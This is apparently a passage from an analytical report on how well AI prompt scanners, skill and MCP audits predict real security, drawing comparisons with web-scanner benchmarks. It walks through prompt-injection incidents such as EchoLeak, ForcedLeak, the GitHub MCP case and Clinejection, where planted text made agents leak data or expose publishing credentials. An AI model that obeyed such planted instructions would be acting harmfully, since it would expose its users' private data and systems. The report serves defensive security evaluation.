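In *We scanned 1646 real AI system prompts*, the tool's developer, MinYi Xie, reports that 78.3% of the prompts got an F and that the average score was 36. These scores rate the text of the prompts and don't measure how many of the systems an attacker could hijack. Xie also writes that a prompt with no defensive keywords is "guaranteed to be weaker", but acknowledges in the same article that training may protect a model without them.

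The grades depend on arbitrary boundaries. Xie's article gives an F to any score below 45, while the documentation for version 1.3.0 gives an F only to scores below 30. The average prompt would get an F on the first scale and a D on the second.

The search patterns may also match too much. By Xie's count, about 91% of the prompts had an instruction to protect data, such as the system prompt itself. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined about 10,000 custom versions of ChatGPT and found explicit defensive statements in only 21.5%. Custom versions of ChatGPT also made up 84% of Xie's collection. The samples differ, but the large gap suggests that some of the audit's matches are not defences.

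The GPT study provides the closest evidence on how a prompt's wording relates to behaviour. Simple requests extracted the instructions from 77.5% of the GPTs with defensive statements, and the GPTs that resisted better tended to have longer defensive text. *Just Ask* (2026) similarly found that a detailed defence reduced the quality of the prompts attackers recovered by 18.4%, compared with 6% for a plain instruction not to reveal them. An audit score might therefore have some predictive value, but neither study tested audit scores, and both examined leaked prompts rather than hijacked agents.

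Researchers could test the scores directly by running 100 prompts with a wide range of scores on the same model with the same tools, and attacking each prompt equally often. If the scores are useful, prompts with low scores should fail more often. Repeating the test on a second model would show how much the result depends on the model.

### Skill scanners rarely agree

Researchers have studied skill scanners much more closely, because public marketplaces display the scanners' verdicts on thousands of skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examine ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Holzbauer and colleagues compared scanners on skills.sh, which mostly links to skills on GitHub.

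| Study | Skills | Scanners | At least one flagged the skill | All flagged the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.69% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | 3 | 39.0% | 0.72% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 | 5 | 31.0% | 0.12% |

The two ClawHub studies used snapshots taken about three weeks apart, so they are not independent evidence. But in all three studies, scanners flagged many skills and rarely flagged the same ones.

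In the study by Koc and colleagues, NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of skills, the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged 7.75%, and a set of static rules flagged 6.57%. SkillSpector and VirusTotal both flagged 4.9% of skills, compared with the 3.8% expected by chance at their individual rates. Cohen's kappa was at most 0.082 for any pair, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

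The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal passes files to about 70 antivirus engines. The static rules search for dangerous commands and exposed secrets, and SkillSpector assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. One ClawHub skill uses a user's login token to copy their meeting notes to their computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but the registry's final verdict was "clean". Both results can be right, since the skill handles sensitive data but does so openly and for its stated purpose.

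Of the 206 skills the registry judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. This doesn't show that VirusTotal was more accurate, because a model produced nearly all the verdicts after seeing the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have some reason to present the disagreement as specialisation rather than error.

On skills.sh, the share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% by the security company Socket's scanner to 27.3% by a GPT-5.3 judge that Holzbauer and colleagues built. These rates come from larger sets of skills than the 27,111 in the table. A skill's reputation could therefore depend heavily on which scanner its marketplace chose.

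Scanners can also flag the same skill for different reasons. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the findings of four scanners on 386 skills by how each supposed attack would work. Of the resulting pairs of skill and attack mechanism, 79.9% appeared in only one scanner's reports. For example, a skill for sending voice messages passed an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this a serious credential risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector reported missing user warnings but allowed the skill. The other two scanners also allowed it, and their reports didn't mention the token.

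### How often the flags are right

Agreement alone can't show which scanner is correct. To find out, Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discuss their disagreements. The percentages below are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which they drew the sample.

| Scanner | Flags that people agreed with | Share of people's flags that it found |
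|---|---|---|
| Model-based scanner | 67% | 61% |
| Static rules | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

People would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged, but they were looking for any concern that deserved human review, a much broader category than malware. The 276 skills also may not represent the whole registry, because they were the ones whose files exactly matched an older archive.

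Holzbauer and colleagues got a very different result when they checked whether flagged skills made sense within their GitHub projects. They took 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 judge had flagged and had a model read parts of each project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This figure is probably too reassuring. Two researchers checked a random sample of 20 projects and judged all 18 that were still available to be harmless. By the earlier calculation for a scan with no successes, the true malicious share could still be as high as about 15%. An otherwise ordinary project could also contain a malicious skill.

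The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A skill that handles a password carelessly may deserve a review even if its author meant no harm, so Xiong and Zhang would count a flag on it as correct, while Holzbauer and colleagues would count it as a false alarm.

### Tests with known malicious skills

Truong-Le and colleagues instead started with labelled skills and ran several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. They took the malicious skills from two public collections and kept the original labels.

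| Scanner | Malicious skills found, out of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |

YARA, a general tool for matching malware patterns, found 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones, so its alerts did little to distinguish the two. Microsoft's tool wasn't designed for skills either. With a model added, Cisco's scanner found fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones, though a larger model might have done better.

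Some of the false alarms may have been correct warnings. Two-thirds of the skills counted as harmless in the full collection of 700 came from a public list, and the researchers had not checked them for security problems.

The test also had a much higher proportion of malicious skills, 57%, than anyone would expect in a marketplace. Suppose 100 skills in a marketplace of 10,000 are malicious, and a scanner finds 91 of them. If it also flags 14% of the harmless skills, it will raise 1,386 false alarms, and only about one flag in 16 will be correct. Cisco's scanner flagged 14% of all skills on skills.sh, so 14% is a more realistic false-alarm rate for a marketplace than the 55% in the test.

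*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found that its detector reacted to instructions about security and secrets even when a skill used them for a harmless purpose, which caused false alarms. Of the 133 skills that both of the study's detectors flagged, only 3 were false alarms. Agreement between scanners can therefore be a good reason to review a skill first, but a marketplace that acted only on agreement would miss most of what its scanners find.

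Truong-Le and colleagues also tested how much running the skill helps. Their system used language models to judge each skill's contents, and found 54 of the 80 malicious skills with 21 false alarms. When they added records from a restricted test run, it found 63 with only 5 false alarms. Adding static findings as well raised the number found to 68, still with 5 false alarms. The researchers were testing their own design, but they changed only the evidence between tests, so the improvement probably came from watching what the skills did.

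### Checks of MCP servers

Scanners of MCP servers have a similar problem when they judge a tool by its description. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traces false alarms from Cisco's product to a model that read the tools' descriptions but not their code, and so labelled legitimate but powerful tools unsafe. A tool that cleans up old files, for example, needs to be able to delete them.

*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) compares Cisco's mcp-scanner, run in a mode that reads source code, with other detectors on the same 100 servers. Cisco has also added the 12 wording checks from prompt-defense-audit to mcp-scanner, according to ppcvote's *Cisco Merged My PR in 39 Minutes*. A finding from mcp-scanner could now concern a server's code, its tool descriptions or a missing sentence in a prompt, so it is important to ask which mode a report used.

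Audits do better on plain facts about the code. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), one person checked 42 reports that a server relied on outside software without specifying a fixed version, and 39 were correct. It is much easier to tell whether a version number is missing than whether a tool's author is malicious.

### The case for static audits

Static audits are fast and inexpensive enough to run on every skill. A wording audit takes less than five milliseconds and sends no data to an outside service. Even the project-reading analysis by Holzbauer and colleagues cost about one cent per case. Human reviewers could not read every skill on skills.sh, which listed more than 1.3 million in October 2026, according to Gao and colleagues. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars or comments from users.

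Rule-based audits are also repeatable, and a developer can trace each finding to a particular rule. LLMArmor's makers suggest running their tool on every code change and saving garak, which can take hours, for major releases.

The best reason to read the files is to find what a test through the chat window can easily miss. An agent might have permission to delete customer records but never delete any in 300 attacks, while a reader would see the permission in its settings immediately. If the company then removes that permission, a prompt injection can't use it, even if the model follows the attack's instructions completely.

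## Flaws found in deployed AI products

An agent's data and permissions also determine how much harm a real prompt injection can do. Since 2025, security researchers have shown that planted text could make assistants from Microsoft, Salesforce and Atlassian leak private information. In February 2026, someone published a tampered version of Cline, a popular coding tool, probably using a credential stolen through a prompt injection.

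### Flaws that could leak private data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs warned Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, send confidential data to an attacker. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, because Copilot searches a user's messages and documents for material to use in its answers and could find the email on its own. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and a safeguard that removes links. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025. Microsoft says no attacker reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

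A year later, the security company Varonis found another flaw in the business version of Copilot. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, lists emails, meeting details, company files and login codes among the data at risk. This time the victim had to click a link, and Copilot could treat text inside the link as an instruction. The Next Web points out that tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, said in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that there were no reports of attackers using the flaw.

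In July 2025, Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents. Noma gave it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Attackers could put hostile text in a web form meant for potential customers, and the agent that later read the form also had access to the company's customer records. The flaw affected any company that used Agentforce with the form switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma described what attackers could have stolen but did not report an actual theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* says Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited.

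Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a similar problem for agents connected to GitHub. Anyone can post a bug report on a public project. If the project's owner asked an agent to read the reports, a hostile report could make the agent copy data from the owner's private projects into the public one. Invariant Labs used its own demonstration account, so no real user lost data. GitHub could not fix this by patching its server, because the server worked as designed and the danger came from combining public text with private access. Invariant Labs advises users to limit which projects an agent can open, and suggests a rule that allows only one project per session.

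An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. He recommends removing one of the three, usually the ability to send information out. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses limits that ability. The agent may still follow a malicious instruction, but it can send the data to fewer places.

Fixing one flaw often leaves others. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that Varonis had found another chain of flaws in Copilot, which Microsoft again fixed on its servers. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more attack methods. Rerunning the EchoLeak attack after the 2025 patch could have confirmed that the patch worked, but would have revealed little about these later flaws.

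### The attack on Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with 5 million installations, according to its developers. On 21 December 2025, they set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and that the report's title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands, and it shared stored files with the process that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could therefore have used the agent to reach that process and steal the publishing credentials.

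Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a site developers use to install software. On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

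The altered version also installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry appears in the audit studies. Corgea's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* reproduces the official advisory, which describes OpenClaw as unrelated and not malicious. A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low. But an attacker could have used the same credential to deliver software that stole developers' passwords.

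*Clinejection* does not establish how the attacker first got in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan announced the flaw, then reused it. The attacker may therefore have needed little skill to find a working prompt injection.

Cline's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's 13-model contest. When Khan tested a copy of Cline's project, the model followed his planted text every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. A company that chose Opus 4.5 for its contest score could still have built an agent as vulnerable as Cline's.

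### What a scan could have tested

The table below compares the five cases with three kinds of scan. Its entries are inferred from how the flaws worked and what scanners can test, not from actual scans.

| Flaw | Bare model | Chat window | Whole application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Miss; there is no mailbox | Miss; the text came by email | Possible, with a test mailbox and an attack that beats the filter |
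| GitHub | Miss; there are no private projects | Miss; the text came from a bug report | Likely, with a planted report and a private test project |
| ForcedLeak | Miss; there are no customer records | Miss; the text came from a web form | Possible, if the scan uses the form |
| SearchLeak | Miss; there is no search tool | Partial; a tester could type the link's text | Possible, if the scan also opens links |
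| Cline | Miss; there are no commands to run | Not applicable; the agent had no chat window | Likely, in a copy of the project |

A scan of the bare model might still have shown that the model sometimes follows planted instructions. That warning would have been useful, but it applies to nearly every model, and Salesforce wouldn't have learned from it that its web form needed checking.

All five cases involved prompt injection, so a scan made up mostly of jailbreaks would have been a poor test for them. Jason Ross, a product security specialist at Salesforce, also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaks in TechTargetジャパン's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* (2026), a Japanese trade article. He considers injection the real security risk for company IT departments because it can expose internal data and systems.

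Scanners can test whole applications, but only if the person setting up the scan connects the right parts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that the agent memory, roles and permissions mentioned in PyRIT tests are simulated, not enforced by a system. A model might pass a test by refusing to open a private project, even though its GitHub credential gives it access. A tester would have to run the real agent with that credential to find out whether it would open the project.

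The judge also has to check wherever data could leak. In SearchLeak, Copilot could put private data into a request to another server, so a judge that read only Copilot's visible answer might have recorded the attack as failed even though data was leaking.

The Cline flaw was live for about seven weeks, and a static audit during that time would probably have caught it before the attack. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman, who works for the security company Aikido, describes the same kind of mistake in other projects and links to free rules for finding it. Daelman calls the setting that let anyone start Cline's type of agent "extremely dangerous", and an audit could have checked for it.

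Security settings can also make a product look safer than it is. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that planted text could make Atlassian's assistant leak data despite an organisation-wide control on web searches. An audit of the settings alone would presumably have recorded that control as working. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian fixed a separate flaw in the assistant that an attacker could trigger with a link.

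### Flaws that automated tools found first

The clearest success for automated testing comes from ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that an automated attacker it had trained had discovered a new class of prompt injection. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made it send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

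This attacker could try each attack in a simulator and read the target model's private reasoning before choosing a final version. Commercial scanners usually lack this help. The Atlas result therefore shows that automated tools can find serious new flaws before anyone else reports them, but not that a product on the market would have found these flaws.

OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, also found real weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed the flaws that GPT-Red used against the office vending machine, and was testing new safeguards when it announced the results in July 2026. An early version of GPT-Red found another new kind of attack, whose success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reduced that rate to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

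Invariant Labs credits its automated analyser with finding the GitHub flaw. The analyser looks for dangerous ways information could pass between an agent's tools, so it is more like a static audit than a scanner that sends thousands of prompts. Invariant Labs (2025) later added a preview of this method to its MCP-scan tool. The company sells security products, and it doesn't separate the analyser's work from its researchers', so outsiders can't tell how much the analyser did alone.

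Aikido's findings are harder to credit to a tool. Its researchers found the weakness in the projects of at least five Fortune 500 companies and in Google's Gemini CLI project, which Google fixed within four days. Aikido sells a scanner that detects the problem, but Daelman doesn't say that the scanner found it first. People may have discovered the pattern and then written the scanner's rules. Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities* describes a similar sequence at Novee, whose researchers found a serious flaw in the coding tool Cursor and then built their techniques into an automated tester.

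None of these reports credits garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo with the discovery. That is weak evidence against these free scanners, because a company that uses one to find a flaw before release has little reason to publish it.

### What published cases leave out

Published flaws in deployed products can show how a particular scan might fail, but they can't show what share of flaws a scanner catches overall. Suppose 1,000 products each have one serious flaw, and scans catch 900 of them before release. If researchers later find and publish five of the remaining 100, all five reports will concern products that passed a scan. A reader could conclude from those reports that scanning never works, even though it caught 90% of the flaws.

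Attacks that nobody notices also go unreported. Microsoft is well placed to know whether anyone exploited EchoLeak, but it has an interest in reassuring customers. Failed attempts usually go unreported too, so the number of successful attacks isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

Attackers appear to be using prompt injection already. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Ordinary companies may also inject prompts. According to *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and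 the agents' operating instructions. The company had used the prompts to counter abuse.

Incident databases can overstate the harm a flaw has caused. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, treats the flaw as having directly caused harm, but ThaiCERT described it as a research demonstration with no reported attacks. A count of thefts that included such entries would be too high.

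### Scan results and later break-ins

One case connects scan results with a later break-in, although the intruder was a security company and the flaw was not a prompt injection. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how its automated agent attacked Lilli, the consulting firm's internal AI system, in February 2026. Within two hours, the agent could read and change Lilli's database through a form of SQL injection. CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners had found no problems in more than two years, and that ZAP, a free web application scanner, also missed the flaw.

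CodeWall, which sells automated testing, gives no source for its claim about McKinsey's scanners. It says the database held 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files, but the published evidence doesn't fully show how much the agent could reach. McKinsey closed the unprotected access points within two days of CodeWall's warning, which suggests the flaw was real.

DHInsights reports that Promptfoo treated the case as a conventional security failure. A prompt scanner that attacked Lilli through its chat window would probably have missed it. Even a perfect score would have offered little protection, because Lilli's system prompts were in the same database and an intruder could have rewritten them after the scan.

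A single case can't show whether companies with good scan results suffer fewer break-ins. To find out, researchers would have to record the scan results of many companies and then follow them for a year or more. They would also need to account for how attractive each company is to attackers and how well it detects intrusions, since a company that keeps poor records may appear to have had no break-ins. If 2% of companies with poor results and 1% of those with good results suffered a break-in each year, the study would need roughly 2,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

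## The record of automated scanners in software security

Researchers have tested web scanners on applications with known flaws since at least 2006, so these tools have a longer record than prompt scanners. That record is useful because nobody has compared the prompt-scan results of thousands of companies with their later break-ins.

A web scanner works much like a prompt scanner, but it also has a crawler, which follows links and fills in forms to find the places where the application accepts input. The scanner then sends hostile input to each place and checks the responses for signs that an attack worked. If the crawler misses a page, the scanner can't find any flaws on it.

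### Two studies from 2010

For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna built a photo-sharing site called WackoPicko and planted 16 flaws in it. They ran 11 scanners on the site, eight commercial and three free, with prices of up to $32,500. They ran each scanner in three ways: with only the site's address, with a member's login, and after a person had directed it to the vulnerable pages.

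Even with the most help, no scanner found more than six of the 16 flaws, and all 11 together found eight. A group of students with average security skills found 15, including kinds of flaw that the scanners missed. The paper doesn't say how many students took part or how long they spent, so its results can't be used to compare a scanner with one person.

The table lists the eight flaws that every scanner missed.

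| Flaw | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Session numbers for administrators go up by one each time, so an attacker can guess them | The site creates the number only after an administrator logs in, and the researchers gave the scanners no administrator's login |
| The administrator's password is easy to guess | One scanner guessed it but did not report that it had logged in |
| Changing a number in a link opens another member's profile | Only one scanner tried a number that worked, and none could tell which pages should require a login |
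| A database command hidden in a new member's name runs later, on another page | Five scanners created accounts, but none found the flaw |
| An uploaded photo can overwrite other files | Only two scanners managed to upload photos of their own, after a person had shown them how |
| A photo comment can carry hostile code, but the member must first confirm a preview | One scanner planted working code but did not report it |
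| Anyone with the link can open a photo that members have to buy | A scanner would need to know that the photo isn't free |
| A discount coupon works any number of times | A scanner would need to know that a coupon should work once |

Many of these attacks failed because the scanner never delivered them. Two scanners also did not recognise the guestbook's comment box as a place to enter text, so they missed an ordinary flaw there until a person filled in the form for them. Another, while crawling a calendar, kept following the link to the next day until it ran out of memory. Doupé and colleagues concluded that reaching the pages was as important and as difficult as detecting the flaws.

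A logic flaw is a mistake in an application's rules. For example, a store might let a customer apply the same coupon repeatedly until the order costs nothing. Each request is one that an honest customer might send, and it contains no strange characters and produces no error message. A scanner that looks for those signs therefore has nothing to detect, though a person who has used a coupon before can see the problem immediately.

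The number of false alarms also varied. WebInspect, a commercial product, produced between 215 and 317 per scan, while none of the other ten scanners produced more than 26. More expensive scanners were not reliably better. Burp, which cost about $190, found six flaws, while AppScan, which cost at least $17,550, found five.

Bau's *State of the Art*, the other 2010 study, compared the flaws that eight scanners tested for with the flaws people were finding in real web applications. The team also ran the scanners on old versions of real applications with publicly known flaws. According to Khalil (2018), in *Why Johnny Still Can’t Pentest*, the scanners were very good at detecting leaked information and poorly managed login sessions. They found about half of the SQL injection flaws and half of the cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

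The scanners did much worse on cross-channel flaws and found few of them. In these flaws, hostile text enters an application by a route other than the web page where it later does damage. Indirect prompt injection works in a similar way, as in the email attack on Copilot.

### Better crawling, and the same eight flaws

A web application often behaves differently after a user has done something. A shop, for example, may show a link to past orders only to customers who have logged in. For *Enemy of the State* (2012), Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues built a scanner that tracks these changes. If it sends the same request twice and gets a page with different links, it assumes that a request in between changed the application's state. It then identifies which request was probably responsible, so that it can test each page in every state it has found.

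The researchers compared the new scanner with two free ones, w3af and Skipfish, on eight applications. The new scanner used w3af's attacks, so any difference in how much of an application the two reached came from the crawling. It ran more of the application's code than either free scanner on all eight. On phpBB 2, a discussion forum, it ran 38% more code than a simple page downloader, while w3af ran only 1% more.

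The new scanner found three flaws that both rivals had missed, a modest gain. Running more code did not always reveal more flaws. On a newer version of the forum, the scanner ran more than twice as much of the code as the page downloader did but found no flaws. That version may have had none of the kind the scanner could detect, since nobody had a complete list of the forum's flaws.

In 2018, Khalil tested five free scanners and the professional version of Burp on WackoPicko. All six missed the same eight flaws that the 11 scanners had missed in 2010. Burp found the other eight, two more than any scanner had found in the earlier study. The best result therefore improved, but only on flaws that scanners could already detect.

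The lack of progress on half the list in eight years looks bad, especially as WackoPicko was public and the scanners' makers could have practised on it. However, Khalil tested mostly free tools, including Skipfish, which its makers had not updated for years, so the result is weaker evidence about the best commercial scanners of 2018.

Khalil also found that setting up a scanner properly could matter more than which scanner was used. On WAVSEP, a public collection of small test pages, Skipfish found 4% of the flaws with its default settings and 62.6% after configuration. Researchers don't always agree on the right settings. On a separate test of link-following, the scanner Vega scored 16% for Khalil and 50% for another tester, Shay Chen. Khalil could not tell which of them had made the mistake.

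### How test results became advertising

Doupé and colleagues, who created WackoPicko, ranked the 11 scanners by giving points for each flaw found, based on how hard it was to reach and detect. Acunetix came first with 14 points, and three others had 13. Each of the four had found six flaws, so the difficulty points decided the winner. They describe those points as subjective.

Acunetix announced on its blog that its scanner had "placed first". The post quotes the paper's description of how thorough it was but doesn't mention that the winner missed ten of the 16 flaws. A later version of the post gives first place to the scanner of Invicti, a brand that now belongs to the same company. That scanner, formerly called Netsparker, was not among the 11 tools tested. The change is probably just rebranding, but a reader could easily think that Invicti's scanner had won the comparison.

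Invicti has also advertised its results on WAVSEP. In Chen's 2017–2018 tests, Invicti's scanner found every flaw in all six categories, while four competitors averaged between 84% and 97%. Several large vendors did not take part. These scores are far above what any scanner achieved on WackoPicko. One reason may be that WAVSEP consists of many small test cases rather than a complete site to explore. Vendors may also have practiced on it, since anyone can download WAVSEP and fix whatever their scanner misses before the next round. That is a good use of a public test, but it makes a score of 100% less informative about how well the scanner would do on a site its maker has never seen.

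Some vendors run the comparison themselves. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells a web scanner, included its own product among the six tested in *A comprehensive benchmark of web application vulnerability scanners* (2024). The company showed signs of good faith by using two deliberately vulnerable applications built by other people, publishing its data, and reporting that its own product came second on both (once in a tie). On the older application, Burp found 29 of 39 flaws, Rapid7's scanner 19 and Acunetix 18. The free scanner ZAP reported 88 SQL injection flaws that did not exist.

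The benchmark calculates a scanner's detection rate as a share of the real flaws that at least one of the six scanners reported, so a flaw that all six missed doesn't lower any scanner's rate. For example, Acunetix found 6 of WackoPicko's 16 flaws, or 38%. Counting only the eight flaws that at least one scanner found would have raised its score to 75% and left the coupon flaw out of the results.

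In March 2026, Invicti (2026) announced that its scanner had won a test of four products by Miercom, a testing company. Invicti said its scanner was the only one to find all 31 critical flaws in 11 applications. However, its published table lists 63 critical flaws, 31 of them in a single application. Invicti praises the test for not relying on measures defined by vendors, but Invicti gave Miercom the list of flaws in the test applications. Miercom says it also built its own applications to check that the results were not engineered in advance. Invicti doesn't say who paid for the test.

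The scores in the table can also depend heavily on severity labels. StackHawk's product scored zero for critical flaws on every application, but on one of them it reported 26 findings and rated 22 "high". If its developers don't use the label "critical", it would have scored zero whatever it found. Tenable's scanner reported nine critical flaws in an application that had four according to Invicti's list. The extra five could be false alarms, duplicates or real flaws missing from the list, and readers can't tell which because the table gives only totals.

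### Static analysers and planted flaws

Static analysers examine source code without running it, much as audits of prompts and skills examine an AI system's files. NIST has tested these analysers since 2008 in a series of studies called the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE). Toolmakers run their own tools on programs that NIST supplies, and researchers led by NIST then examine the reports. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI* describes the project as non-competitive, so no toolmaker can advertise itself as the winner.

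NIST's researchers wanted test programs with realistic code, a complete record of the flaws, and enough flaws for reliable statistics. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* explains that no one kind of program had all three, so the fifth study had to use three kinds. Ordinary software is realistic, but nobody knows all its flaws. Old versions with publicly recorded flaws are realistic too, but each has only a few of these. Small artificial programs can contain thousands of known flaws, but don't resemble the software people use.

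For the sixth study, the researchers planted flaws in real software. One test program, described by Loembe in *SATE VI Preliminary Results*, was a 2009 version of the network tool Wireshark with about two million lines of code and 75 bugs inserted by hand. The team gave partial credit for warnings that could lead a developer to a bug without identifying it exactly. They also ran each tool on a corrected version of the program, because a tool that gives the same warning after the bug is fixed had not really detected it. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023), in *SATE VI Report*, found that results varied widely between tools and between programs, and that the tools had more trouble with complex code.

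Artificial test programs can make a tool look more accurate than it would be on real software. CAS, the Center for Assured Software at the US National Security Agency, considers a crude tool that searches for a suspicious command and reports every use of it. CAS's test programs contain only one or two harmless uses of a command for each dangerous one. With one harmless use per flaw, the tool finds 100% of the flaws, and half of its warnings are correct. In a real program with 999 harmless uses for every dangerous one, only one in a thousand of its warnings would be correct.

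CAS therefore gives credit only if a tool reports the flaw and stays silent on the harmless code beside it. The crude tool would score zero. The OWASP Benchmark, a free set of 2,740 small Java test cases, uses a similar idea. Its score is

score = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of real flaws that the tool reports and FPR is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly reports. A tool that flags everything scores 100% − 100% = 0. The same difference determines how much of a real change in an attack success rate survives an imperfect judge, so it would also be a useful number for a prompt scanner to publish.

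The 2012 experiment shows how much a scanner's results can differ between planted flaws and real software. On WackoPicko, whose flaws were planted, w3af reported five, all genuine. On the other seven applications, which were written for ordinary use, it reported 11 flaws, and only one was genuine. Someone who tested w3af only on WackoPicko would have concluded that it never raised a false alarm. Skipfish did better on the seven, where 17 of the 24 flaws it reported were genuine, although 14 of those 17 had a single cause.

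Planted flaws can also make a tool look worse than it is. Doupé and colleagues hid some of WackoPicko's flaws behind obstacles, such as a form generated by JavaScript and another written in Flash, which websites have since abandoned. A real site with simpler pages might be easier to scan.

Testing only real applications creates a different problem when tools are compared by the flaws they report, because false alarms count as well as discoveries. *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing* (2025) ran nine free tools on 75 real web applications and compared them by the number and severity of the flaws they reported. Four of the tools read the code and five attacked the running application. This is a large sample of the software that companies use, but ZAP's 88 false reports of SQL injection would have counted in its favour unless someone had checked them.

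### Scanning to satisfy the payment-card rules

Web scanning became compulsory for many businesses before researchers had measured it well. Doupé and colleagues noted in 2010 that several security standards already required it, most notably PCI DSS, the standard for businesses that handle payment cards. Bau's slides describe automated scanning as an accepted way to comply.

Under these rules, a business whose card systems are connected to the internet must have an approved company scan them at least once every three months. Each flaw gets a severity score from 0 to 10, and the business generally fails if any flaw scores 4 or more, whereas prompt scanning has no comparable pass mark. A business that fails must fix the flaw and scan again until it passes.

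A pass is good evidence that the business has dealt with well-known flaws in the systems the scanner reached, but it shows little else. A shop with WackoPicko's coupon flaw, which lets customers get photos for free, could pass every quarter.

No published study appears to have compared breaches at businesses that passed their scans with breaches at similar businesses that failed. Even if businesses that pass every quarter suffered fewer breaches than others, the scans might not be the reason, because those businesses probably also have more security staff and newer software.

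A scan can miss a publicly known flaw, the kind it should be best at finding. Khalil mentions the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the personal information of 143 million people in the United States. The attackers used a flaw that had been public for two months and that Equifax had not patched. Richard Smith, the company's former chief executive, told Congress that Equifax had scanned its systems for the flaw after being warned about it and that the scans had not found it. The scan results gave people in the company a reason to think the problem was under control when it wasn't.

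A scanner can also weaken security if it replaces human testing. Invicti quotes a satisfied customer, a chief information security officer, who says that spending on penetration tests by outside experts fell by about 60% almost immediately, and to about 20% of its original level the following year. A company that cuts its human testing by four-fifths may miss flaws like the seven that students found in WackoPicko and no scanner did. The saving could be sensible if the outside experts had mostly been finding flaws that a scanner can detect.

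### Where the comparison with prompt scanners holds

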